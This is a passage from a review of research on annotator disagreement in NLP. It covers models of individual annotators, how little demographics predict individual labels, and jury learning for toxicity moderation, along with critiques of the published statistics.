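| DeMeVa (second) | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter (third) | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Always the most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL and DeMeVa both gave a language model examples of each annotator's past labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ten examples per person. Opt-ICL's team also trained its model on each dataset, and found that the examples greatly improved its predictions while demographics added almost nothing. Twinhter, a smaller BERT-based system, won on paraphrase and inference, where the same four people had labelled all 500 items.

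On irony, only Opt-ICL was significantly better than always choosing the most frequent label, and it got fewer than three more labels right in every 100. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect the task was hard because it had so many annotators (506). But the sarcasm dataset had 872 annotators with far fewer labels each (about 37, compared with 186 for irony), and the best systems clearly did better there than always choosing the most frequent label. Irony may be harder to predict from the text, which would fit the small gains that Mokhberian and colleagues found.

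The top three teams all derived their soft labels from their predictions for individuals, but this isn't essential. PromotionGo, which used no information about annotators, tied with Opt-ICL for first place on soft labels for irony. The competition didn't test how well systems predict new annotators' labels, because everyone in the test data had appeared in the training data.

### Results from 2026

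*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. On several datasets, this approach was more accurate than both majority-vote and individual models, and it took less compute than training a model per annotator. Grouping people by agreement is easiest when they have labelled many of the same items, so it would be difficult with the Kumar dataset.

Chen and colleagues trained language models to reproduce an annotator's explanations as well as their labels. They first trained a separate add-on to the model for each annotator. They then trained it on pairs of answers to the same item, one from the target annotator and one from someone else, to make the target's answer more probable relative to the other. They treated the other answer as valid but less typical of the target annotator.

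This second step made the output more recognisable as the target annotator's. Giving the model 50 past examples or a value profile, without training it, worked less well and less reliably. That seems to conflict with DeMeVa's second place, but Chen and colleagues used small models, with three to four billion parameters, which may make poorer use of examples.

Imitating an annotator's explanations is also different from predicting their labels. In the inference dataset, both answers in each pair had the same label, so the second step mostly taught the model how the target annotator explains a choice.

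## How well demographics predict an individual's label

Groups of annotators can differ on average even when knowing a person's group barely helps to predict that person's labels. This happens when the differences between group averages are small compared with the differences among each group's members. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people whose sex, age and race matched the US population. Ratings of offensiveness and politeness differed significantly by race and age. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the same ratings and found that adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education made almost no difference to its predictions for new annotators.

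### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the average behaviour of their group. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates (a correlation of −0.53), yet foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12). Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

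A reversal like this is unlikely in annotation research, because researchers usually calculate group averages from individuals' ratings. The risk is exaggerating how much a person's group reveals. For example, *Annotators with Attitudes* found a gap of 0.30 standard deviations between Black and white annotators. With a gap that size, someone who used race to guess whether a Black or a white annotator was stricter about anti-Black posts would be right only 58% of the time.

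The same difference matters much more for panels. With 25 people from each group, the Black panel's average would be higher about 86% of the time, and with 100 from each, about 98% of the time. A developer recruiting a large pool can't ignore this difference, even though it does little to predict any one member's labels.

### How much of a rating demographics explain

Splitting an annotator's strictness into a group part and an individual part gives a simple mixed model:

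rating = overall average + item severity + group difference + individual difference + noise

The group difference is how far the average rating in the annotator's group is from the overall average, and the individual difference is how far the annotator's own average is from their group's. Noise is everything else, including misreadings, moods and a person's reaction to a particular item. If these parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. Demographics can help a model predict only the group difference, whereas an annotator's past labels can also reveal the individual difference.

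When two groups differ by d standard deviations and one of them makes up a share p of the sample, the group difference explains this share of the variance:

share explained = d²p(1 − p) ÷ (1 + d²p(1 − p))

In the 15-post study by Sap and colleagues, where about 13% of participants were Black, race explains about 1% of the variance in how offensive participants found the anti-Black posts (d = 0.30). It would explain only 2.2% even in an evenly split sample. Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs explain 26% of the variance in ratings of offensiveness (r = −0.513) and 33% in ratings of how racist the posts were (r = −0.574). Knowing someone's race would therefore reduce the typical error in predicting their offensiveness rating by about 0.5%, while knowing their score on the beliefs scale would reduce it by about 14%.

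These figures are for each person's average rating over five posts, and averaging removes much of the noise. If noise and stable differences between people contributed equally to a single rating, the shares for single ratings would be about 16% for beliefs and 0.6% for race.

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) fitted a similar model to ten datasets but did not separate individual differences from noise. Some of its results are below, with a survey of US voters for comparison.

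| Dataset | Information about people | Explained by that information | Explained by the text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, politeness | Demographics | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | Demographics | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| *Annotators with Attitudes*, larger set of posts | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Kumar and colleagues, toxicity | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
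| Vote in the 2012 US presidential election | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

The 4.5% for *Annotators with Attitudes* is far below the 26% for beliefs alone in the 15-post study. The larger set mixes anti-Black posts with posts in African American English (AAE), and some attitudes had opposite effects on the two. Hu and Collier's model gives each attribute the same effect on every text, so opposite effects cancel out. It also predicts single ratings instead of averages.

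Small samples can make personal information look more useful than it is. When Hu and Collier repeated the analysis on a sample of 600 from the Kumar dataset, the share of variation explained by personal information rose from 10.6% to 20%, probably because a regression with many variables can fit chance patterns in a small sample. Asking annotators more questions doesn't guarantee that the answers will predict much. The model in *iNews* (2025) used 47 facts about each annotator to predict how strongly they reacted emotionally to news posts, and most of the individual effects were below 0.005.

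Annotators' inconsistency limits how well any method can predict their labels, even one that uses their past labels. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) tested models of individual annotators on a task in which people name the unstated link between two pieces of text, such as a cause or a contrast. The models had particular trouble with annotators who were inconsistent on difficult items. If someone would choose a different label on another day, neither their demographics nor their past labels can predict that choice. Most annotation datasets can't show how often this happens, because each person labels an item only once.

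### Real groups against shuffled groups

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics improve a model that already learns from each annotator's own labels. Their original model connected a shared language model to a separate output layer for each of 5,002 annotators. Between the two, they added a layer for each demographic group, so that all women's predictions, for example, passed through the same group layer. They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time.

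A group layer adds about 590,000 adjustable numbers, which could improve predictions even if the groups were unrelated to how people label. The researchers therefore trained a control version with the same layers but shuffled the annotators among the groups, keeping group sizes about the same. If demographics help, the model should predict better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones.

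Adding layers for annotators' demographic groups to the model did not consistently improve its predictions of their labels. For women, macro-average F1, which gives the "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels equal weight, was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 when annotators were shuffled between groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The largest apparent gains were in small groups, where scores also varied most between runs. Across 12 splits of the data, no group had a significant gain in more than two after correction for multiple tests.

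This is good evidence that these four attributes add little once a model has a person's own labels. It is weaker evidence about models without such labels, and the study did not include race or politics. The scoring method can also miss small differences. If 60% of one group and 70% of another would call a comment toxic, the best guess for a member of either group is "toxic", so knowing the group changes the model's confidence but not its answer.

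### Rare profiles that work as an ID

The 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether four demographic attributes together help a model predict an individual's label better than the text alone. The five tasks were rating the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The data contained 147,297 annotations from 2,614 people in the US. For each task, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the text alone, the text with demographics, the text with the annotator's ID number, and the text with both. They trained each version 30 times to measure the variation between runs.

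For annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions in all five tasks, but much less than annotator IDs did. Adding demographics to the IDs did not improve predictions further.

If the model had learned how age or race affects ratings, demographics should also have helped it predict new annotators' ratings, but they hardly did. The researchers suspected that the model had instead used demographics to recognise individuals. Among the college graduates who rated offensiveness, 17 were white women in their fifties, but only one was a Black man in his sixties, so his demographic profile was enough to identify him.

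To check this, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose profile was unique with those who shared one of the most common profiles. Demographics improved predictions most for people with unique profiles and gave no consistent improvement for people with common ones. The researchers acknowledge that people with rare profiles may instead have had unusual experiences that affect their labels more strongly. The failure with new annotators favours the first explanation, though a model might also need several people with a rare profile to learn what they have in common.

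The test on new annotators could have missed small group differences, because the model was trained on offensiveness ratings from only 183 people. If 13% of them were Black, the margin of error on the gap between Black annotators' average ratings and everyone else's would be about ±0.43 standard deviations, larger than the gap of 0.30 reported in *Annotators with Attitudes*. But the training data for the sentiment task came from 1,036 people, and demographics made no noticeable difference there either.

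### How certain the group differences are

Pei and Jurgens had 262 people each rate the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments, from a set of 1,500. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than white participants, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive than those aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ significantly. In a separate task, people with a college degree rated emails 0.145 points less polite than people with only a high school education. Even on a reading test with correct answers, people with a graduate degree scored about six points higher out of 100.

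These differences are less certain than the published p-values suggest. The statistical model adjusts for each item but has no term for the individual annotator, so it treats 50 ratings from one strict person almost like single ratings from 50 people. The margins of error should be wider by this factor:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of ratings per person, and ρ is the share of the variance remaining after accounting for item severity that comes from differences between people. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the margins of error should be 3.3 times as wide. That ρ isn't extreme, since individual differences accounted for 39.5% of all variance in the 21-country study of offensiveness. The effect of a college degree on politeness ratings would fall from 9.4 standard errors to 2.9 and remain significant. The effect of being 60 to 64 on offensiveness ratings would fall from 6.2 to 1.9, just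 short of significance. The gap between Black and white participants is harder to check, because Pei and Jurgens compared each group with Asian participants in their published results.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their participants' ratings with the comments' original offensiveness scores. White participants' average ratings correlated with these scores at 0.66, and those of Black and Asian participants at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens inferred that the original annotators were probably white, but the whole gap could arise from having fewer ratings by Black and Asian participants. Each comment had about nine ratings, perhaps six from white participants and one from a Black participant. If a single rating's reliability equals the study's alpha of 0.29, the expected correlation for Black participants would be only about 0.42 even if both groups had identical views.

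Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, tested whether men and women differed in labelling emotion in headlines, word similarity, sentiment, and whether a writer is committed to a statement. Their test treated each annotator as one unit. They shuffled the gender labels among annotators up to 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the original groups of men and women did.

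Only the sentiment labels differed significantly by gender (p = 0.021). Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose neutral or the extremes. The difference for word similarity was not quite significant (p = 0.053), even though that dataset's creators deliberately included word pairs that men and women tend to associate differently. In a further 33 tests, Biester and colleagues found no significant evidence that people agreed more with their own gender or that either gender agreed more with the overall label.

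The headline data could hardly have shown a difference between men and women, because only three of each had labelled them. There are only ten ways to split six people into two groups of three, so even the most extreme split would arise by chance one time in ten. The other three datasets had between 353 and 1,480 annotators, so their results are more informative.

### Studies that found larger gains

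Fleisig and colleagues' results conflict with the 2025 study. Their model predicted labels more accurately when given descriptions of the annotators, but not when given ID numbers. Demographics alone reduced its average error from 0.88 to 0.79 points, and using only survey answers about toxic content and internet use reduced it by the same amount.

With every answer available, the model may have recognised individuals, but three answers were enough to reach 0.79: the annotator's race, whether they think toxic posts are a problem, and which social media they use. Recognising individuals can't explain this gain, because a typical annotator gave the same three answers as several hundred others. Each combination of answers had 31 people on average, but some groups were much larger.

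Unstable training might explain the 0.09 reduction in error. A model given only the annotator's gender had an error of 1.0, although it could have matched the text-only model's 0.88 by ignoring gender. If training can raise the error by that much, a single reduction of 0.09 is not strong evidence. It is also unclear why combining race with the annotator's opinion on toxic posts should work so much better than using either alone, since race alone left the error at 0.88 and the opinion alone reduced it only to 0.87.

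The most direct challenge from 2026 is Zhang and Çöltekin's *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They argue that the 2023 study failed because about 20 labels per person are too few to train a separate output layer for each annotator, and because it used one attribute at a time. Their model combines attributes such as education, politics, age and race into one embedding. As in Mokhberian and colleagues' model, training pulls together the embeddings of annotators who agree. They tested it on the Kumar dataset and a collection of hate speech.

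The size of the gain depends heavily on which language model processes the text. The table shows F1 scores for individual labels.

| Language model | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

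Zhang and Çöltekin base their main conclusion on results with Sentence-BERT, which suits their own model but gives the text-only model its worst scores. If we compare the best version of each model, the gain over the text-only model falls to 0.023 for hate speech and 0.032 for toxicity. Some of that gain may come from the training labels, because the text-only model was trained on majority votes and theirs on individual labels.

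They also report that annotators with similar embeddings share an education level 2.6 to 2.9 times as often as expected by chance, and take this as a sign that education is strongly related to people's views. But the model builds each embedding from the annotator's attributes, so people with the same education would tend to have similar embeddings even if education had no effect on their labels.

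### Posts about the annotator's own group

The content being labelled may explain some of the conflict between findings. Biester and colleagues note that studies reporting demographic differences often use racist or hateful posts, which directly concern some annotators' identities, whereas the content in their own tasks mostly did not. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues also expected group layers to help more when posts concern the groups being modelled. Goyal and colleagues' ratings fit this idea, since the posts on which their annotator pools differed most were more likely to mention one of the identities studied.

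A large difference between groups on a few comments can be hard to see in results for all comments. Suppose Black annotators rate comments about Black people 0.8 standard deviations higher than other annotators do, rate everything else the same, and one comment in ten is about Black people. On those comments, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen annotator who isn't Black 71% of the time. Across all comments, the average gap would be only 0.08 standard deviations, and the Black annotator would give the higher rating 52% of the time.

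However, the evidence that models benefit more on such posts is weak. The descriptions used by Fleisig and colleagues reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by 22% for all annotators, but by 18% for annotators who belonged to the group a comment targets. These annotators often come from small groups, so the model had fewer examples to learn from.

The studies also asked different questions about what demographics add, and to what.

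| Study | Starting point | Added information | Annotators in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Text and the person's own labels | One attribute at a time | Already in the training data | No consistent gain |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Text | Four attributes | Already in the training data | Gain, mainly for unique profiles |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Text | Four attributes | New | Almost no gain |
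| Fleisig and colleagues | Text | Demographics and survey answers | Probably mostly in the training data | Error down from 0.88 to 0.69 |
| Zhang and Çöltekin | Text, trained on majority votes | Combined attributes | Mostly in the training data | F1 up by 0.02 to 0.03 with the best language models |

Only one test in the table used entirely new annotators. It was also the only one to show almost no gain, but it didn't include the annotators' politics or beliefs. None of these studies tested whether attitudes predict the labels of new people on posts about their own group, and few datasets would allow such a test. *Who and What?* (2026) analyses four datasets. All four record gender and three record race, but only two record politics and one records moral values.

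## Jury learning: choosing whose labels decide

Demographics poorly predict how one person will label a comment, but the make-up of a panel can still change its verdict. When a developer trains on majority labels, that make-up depends on who happened to sign up for the labelling work. In jury learning, a practitioner, such as the moderator of an online community, specifies what kinds of annotators should sit on the panel. A model then predicts how such annotators would rate a new comment they have not seen, and the predicted ratings determine the label.

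### From 12 seats to a verdict

Gordon and colleagues, who proposed the method, use a default jury of 12, as in many American trials. For each seat, the practitioner names either an individual annotator or a set of characteristics. These can be broad, such as "Black", or narrow, such as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The system then takes five steps:

1. It fills each seat with a randomly chosen annotator from the dataset who fits the description.
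2. It predicts the toxicity rating, from 0 to 4, that each of the 12 would give the comment.
3. It averages the 12 predictions.
4. It repeats the process until it has the averages of 100 juries.
5. It takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

A verdict of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more means that the comment counts as toxic.

The system also shows how often the juries disagreed. Suppose the predicted ratings of eligible annotators average 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group. A single jury's average would have a standard deviation of 0.8/√12, or 0.23, so about a third of juries would average below 1. The median of 100 juries would vary by only about 0.03, so repeating the procedure would almost always give the verdict "toxic". A practitioner who saw only the verdict would not know how many juries of the same make-up disagreed with it.

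Statisticians call this a median-of-means estimate. If the model badly mispredicts a few annotators, the errors distort only the juries those annotators sit on, and extreme juries have little effect on the median. Taking the median can't correct an error about a whole group, because that error affects every jury with seats for the group.

Sampling so many juries also makes individual differences cancel out, so the verdict ends up close to an average of the groups' mean predicted ratings, weighted by the number of seats each group has. Gordon and colleagues model individuals to avoid treating a group as if its members all agreed, and their interface shows where each juror falls within the group's range of opinion. They acknowledge that reducing the disagreement to one verdict still risks an ecological fallacy.

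Averaging ratings can also give a different result from a vote. If four jurors rate a comment 3 and eight rate it 0, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic, although two-thirds of the jury saw nothing wrong with it. For yes-or-no labels, the system takes a majority vote in each jury, so the same comment would pass. A platform may want to give weight to strong feelings, but averaging treats one person's 3 as equal to another's. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, extend the jury idea to language models and warn that people's scores may not be comparable.

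### Borrowing from recommender systems

Each annotator in the Kumar dataset, which Gordon and colleagues used, rated only a tiny share of the comments. Recommender systems fill such gaps by finding people who tend to give similar ratings, as when a streaming service predicts how much someone will like a film from the few they have rated. The service can usually also draw on other viewers' ratings of that film, but a toxicity classifier has to handle comments that nobody has rated. Gordon and colleagues therefore combined a recommender system with a language model.

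The jury learning model uses three kinds of embedding. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, produces the embedding for the comment. The jury model learns an embedding for the annotator's ID and others for the annotator's groups, such as race and political affiliation. A group embedding draws on the ratings of everyone in the group, which helps when an individual has given only a few. The annotator's own embedding captures how that person differs from the group.

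A Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems, joins the embeddings into one list of numbers, x₀. It then processes the list in two ways. The "deep" part is an ordinary neural network, while the "cross" part multiplies features together, layer by layer:

next layer = x₀ ⊙ (W × current layer + b) + current layer

Here ⊙ multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other, and training sets the values of W and b. These products let the model learn that an annotator is strict about swearing but lenient about political insults, a pattern that Mokhberian and colleagues' simple sum of embeddings can't represent.

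Gordon and colleagues first trained BERTweet on a large toxicity dataset from Jigsaw, then trained all the parts together for two passes through the Kumar data. Language models of this kind soon start to memorise their training examples, so the researchers then froze BERTweet and trained the remaining parts for eight more passes.

### Juries that change with the topic

A practitioner can vary the seat assignments from comment to comment. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, six seats stay the same and the other six depend on a hashtag, going to women if the tweet contains #metoo and to Black jurors if it contains #blm. In another, an imagined news-sharing site reserves four seats for the group that a news category concerns.

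The argument for choosing jurors with relevant experience is that they can better judge comments about that experience. Fleisig and colleagues make a similar argument, but the choice is hard to automate. Their system often failed to identify exactly which groups a comment targeted. Hashtags are an even cruder guide because many comments about police violence or harassment don't contain one.

Some comments also concern two groups with opposing interests. If someone cites their religion in objecting to same-sex marriage, both religious and LGBTQ+ annotators have relevant experience. A practitioner who reserves jury seats for only one group has largely decided how the comment will be labelled before the model makes any predictions.

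### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

Someone whose post a platform has removed may want to know whether a different jury would have kept it. Gordon and colleagues answer this with a "counterfactual jury", the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict. Let pₖ be the number of seats group k has now, p*ₖ its number in the new jury, and sₖ the predicted rating for the group. For a comment that the current jury considers acceptable, the system solves a quadratic program:

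minimise Σ(pₖ − p*ₖ)²

subject to Σp*ₖ = 12 and Σp*ₖsₖ ÷ 12 > 1

Each p*ₖ must be a whole number of at least 0. If the jury considers a comment toxic, the final inequality is reversed.

Suppose the model predicts a rating of 0.7 for members of group A and 1.2 for members of group B, and each group has six seats.

| Seats for A | Seats for B | Average rating | Sum of squared changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
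| 6 | 6 | 0.95 | 0 | Not toxic |
| 5 | 7 | 0.99 | 2 | Not toxic |
| 4 | 8 | 1.03 | 8 | Toxic |
| 3 | 9 | 1.08 | 18 | Toxic |

Moving one seat isn't enough, so the counterfactual jury has four members from A and eight from B. If the practitioner could divide seats, moving slightly more than 1.2 would be enough.

Squaring the changes favours several small changes over one large one. With four groups, taking one seat from each of two groups and giving one to each of the other two produces a sum of squares of 4, while moving two seats from one group to another produces 8. Some verdicts have no counterfactual jury. For example, if every group's predicted rating is below 1, no mix of those groups can average more than 1.

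Moving two seats in the example changes the predicted average by 0.08 points, which is less than the model's typical error of 0.27 in predicting the average of ten real people. A counterfactual jury therefore shows how the model's verdict depends on the allocation of seats, but not that real people would have reached the opposite verdict.

### How accurate the predicted ratings are

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments kept out of the training data. The baseline was a BERTweet model trained on aggregated labels, which predicts the same rating for everyone. The table shows the average error in points on the 0-to-4 scale.

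| Model | All annotators | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated baseline | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Groups only | 0.81 | – | – | – | – |
| Groups and annotator ID | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The baseline's predictions were worst for Black annotators, and the full model improved predictions for this group the most. The full model's error was 5% higher for Black annotators than for Asian annotators, while the baseline's was 35% higher.

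The difference between 0.81 and 0.61 shows that the model learned about individuals as well as groups. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) interpret Gordon and colleagues' results as showing that demographics added little, which would fit the later findings of Orlikowski and colleagues. But Gordon and colleagues didn't test a version with annotator IDs and no groups, so their results can't show whether groups add anything once the model has the ID.

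The baseline of 0.90 was also weak. Using a newer embedding model from OpenAI, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, reached an error of 0.75 on the same dataset from the text alone. Adding the annotator's demographics, survey answers and past ratings lowered the error to 0.61, the same as jury learning's. If the two test sets are similar, information about annotators reduces the error of a good text model by about 0.14, half the reduction of 0.29 that Gordon and colleagues' comparison suggests.

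Learned annotator embeddings don't guarantee such a gain. Jaggi and colleagues built a recommender-style model with an embedding for each annotator, and its error was about 0.80, compared with 0.81 for their baseline. Their model had no cross layers, and its best version kept the language model frozen throughout. Either difference might explain why it did so much worse than Gordon and colleagues' model.

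The closest thing to a replication is *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt jury learning with ModernBERT, a newer language model, and compared it with five other methods on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the Kumar dataset. In that dataset, the overlap between annotators in the training and test data was only 40%, compared with 85% to 92% in the others. The model gave all annotators who weren't in the training data the same default embedding.

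Jury learning doesn't need to predict the ratings of new annotators, because all its jurors come from the training data. In Gordon and colleagues' test, the average annotator had about two ratings in the test set and probably about 18 in the training set. But a jury can only represent people who took part in the original labelling. A platform in India can't get Indian jurors from the Kumar dataset, whose annotators were all in the US.

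### Predicting a whole jury's average

Gordon and colleagues tested how well the method predicts a whole jury's ratings, using 550 comments that ten people had rated. They compared the average of the model's predictions for those ten people with their actual average rating. The error was 0.27, while the baseline's error on aggregated labels was 0.41.

This comparison favours jury learning, because the model receives the identities of the ten raters and the baseline doesn't. Gordon and colleagues attribute the gain to this difference. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1, a model that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all annotators would still miss the average of ten raters by about 0.25 points. Part of the baseline's error therefore reflects which ten people happened to rate each comment, and that part would probably shrink with larger panels.

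If the model's errors for the ten people were unrelated, an error of 0.61 per person would fall to about 0.61/√10, or 0.19, for their average. The actual figure of 0.27 suggests that the model often errs in the same direction for several jurors at once, perhaps because it handles the text badly. Sampling more juries can't remove such errors.

These ten people were whoever had rated the comment, not a jury that someone had designed. The most direct test of the method would be to recruit real people who match a practitioner's chosen seats and compare their verdicts with the predicted ones, but the researchers didn't do this.

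### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, most of them from the chat platform Discord, and paid them $40 each. Each moderator saw a sample of comments from a hypothetical platform and assigned 12 jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries and excluded the other two because their moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", whereas the system treated it as a separate identity.

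The annotators in the original dataset were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, or about nine of the 12 seats, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Thirteen moderators said they aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritized groups targeted in the sample comments. The form may have encouraged this mix by listing seven options for race, since spreading the seats evenly across them would give about ten to non-white jurors.

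On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the baseline's decisions. The reversals were more common on comments that divided annotators. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments with reversed decisions, compared with 37.2% for the others.

Some of the 13.6% may not come from the moderators' choices. The jury model and the baseline also differ in design and training data, and two models will often disagree about comments near the threshold even if they represent the same people. Gordon and colleagues could have separated these effects by running a jury with the dataset's original make-up through the jury model, but they don't report doing so. The study shows that moderators choose different juries from the one a dataset provides by default, but it is weaker evidence of how much those choices affect the results.

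The study also doesn't show whether moderators or users would prefer the new decisions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that it did not examine moderation decisions or toxicity ratings in a deployed system.

### How many seats a minority needs

On a jury that mirrors the population, members of a small group would rarely have enough seats to affect a majority vote. To examine the consequences, Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated teams of 20 moderators with different make-ups. They used the Kumar dataset, whose annotators had also said whether each comment should be removed. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed. Chen and Lee then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group of users the team had removed.

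Moderation teams reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when 10% of the moderators were men, but by only 12% when 90% were men. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users got as large a reduction as other users only when about 40% of the moderators were LGB. Teams that matched the US population reduced perceived toxicity least for Black and LGB users.

The simulation may exaggerate the effect of a moderator's identity. A typical comment had only five raters, so the moderator was often the only rater from their racial group. People tend to remove comments they find toxic, so a Black moderator's decisions would appear to suit Black users even if racial groups had identical views on average.

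Chen and Lee also tested rules that combined several moderators' decisions, using a model to predict what people would decide about comments they hadn't rated. The same objection applies less to these results, though they depend on the model's predictions. With a majority vote of five, LGB users got smaller reductions than other users until about 70% of the moderators were LGB, and Black users got smaller reductions than white users until about 60% were Black.

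Chen and Lee call jury learning a promising response because a practitioner can give a group more seats than its share of the population. But equal reductions in perceived toxicity may not be the right goal. Their measure doesn't count the harm to people whose posts moderators remove, so stricter moderation can look like better protection. A platform that wanted to protect readers and also keep acceptable posts would need to decide how many of those posts it was willing to lose.

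### Who controls the jury

Jury learning makes the choice of annotators explicit, but it doesn't settle who should make that choice. Gordon and colleagues give that responsibility to the practitioner. They recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let people try alternatives in a public version of the interface. They compare this to the right of lawyers in US courts to challenge the removal of jurors on improper grounds. However, a platform's users have no judge to uphold their objections, so the platform can ignore them.

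*Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023), a later system, replaces demographic seats with known members of an online community, called "curators". The community's administrators or moderators choose the curators, but members can see whose taste decides what appears in their feed. A model predicts which posts the curators would upvote, using the text of each post and updating its predictions as other members vote. On existing Reddit data, it predicted votes with 82% accuracy, compared with 66% for following the majority of votes.

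Whoever controls the seats could also stack the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept that a practitioner who selects racist jurors, deliberately or not, will get a racist classifier. A company that wants to keep a post up could even use the tool for finding counterfactual juries to search for a composition that would allow it. Publishing the number of seats per group would expose only the crudest abuses, because a practitioner can also select individual annotators by name. A jury of six men and six women could consist of the strictest annotators in the dataset or the most lenient.

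Gordon and colleagues reply that every classifier already reflects someone's choice of annotators, and that an explicit choice is usually better than an accidental one. This is a strong argument against systems with undocumented annotators, such as Perspective API. But it supports disclosure more than it supports simulated juries, since a company could instead recruit its annotators deliberately and document who they are.

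### Votes without discussion

Unlike jurors in a court, simulated jurors don't hear the same evidence or discuss it before they vote, so nobody can explain an unfamiliar slur to the others or change their mind. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only jury selection and group voting. They add that deliberation has its own problems, such as pushing groups towards more extreme positions.

Koshy and colleagues use predictions to choose which cases need several people, but leave the decisions to people. Their system, Venire, predicts how each moderator of a Reddit community would rule on a comment and recommends a panel of moderators when it predicts that they would disagree. In a simulation with the Kumar dataset, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With a smaller dataset based on one community's actual rule, the system had to send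 60% for a similar result.

Venire requires more work from moderators than jury learning does, but a wrong prediction does less harm, because one moderator still reads the comment if the model fails to predict a disagreement. In the main version of the design, moderators can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own, so even these panels don't deliberate before voting.

### Small groups and privacy

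Fewer people fit a juror description as it gets narrower. Only 54 of the 11,262 annotators in Gordon and colleagues' test data were Hispanic conservative men. If their predicted ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error on the group's average is about ±0.21 points, even if all 54 predictions are perfect. Resampling 100 juries doesn't reduce this uncertainty because they all draw on the same few people, so the verdict can look much more certain than it is.

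The interface blocks groups with too few annotators and prompts the practitioner to collect more data. In the moderator study, the researchers had to drop about 4% of the requested seats because the dataset had too few matching annotators. They also recommend checking accuracy for each group separately, since an inaccurate simulation of a minority's views could do more harm than openly leaving the group out.

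Privacy is also hardest to protect for small groups. A practitioner who assigns seats by sexual orientation or politics needs to know these details about annotators, and someone could identify an annotator from a rare combination of attributes. The interface displays each juror's background and past ratings, so making it public, as Gordon and colleagues suggest, would increase this risk. They propose warning annotators and developing ways to limit what an outsider can recover, but treat the conflict between privacy and transparency as unresolved.

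Collecting no demographics wouldn't remove the risk entirely. Jaggi and colleagues predicted annotators' demographics from their other survey answers, such as which social media they used. The predictions were right 47% of the time for race and 63% for gender, so they were somewhat informative but far from reliable.

### Responsibility for the result

A platform could also use a jury to blame an unpopular decision on a diverse panel. But the jurors' votes are only predictions about people who were once paid to rate about 20 comments each, and who neither saw the post nor agreed to the verdict. Gordon and colleagues insist that the organisation remains responsible for its classifier's decisions. Their method can't enforce this, and the organisation still decides which comments go to a jury, when to change the jury's composition, and whether a human moderator can overrule the verdict.

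## How raters' differences enter preference data and reward models

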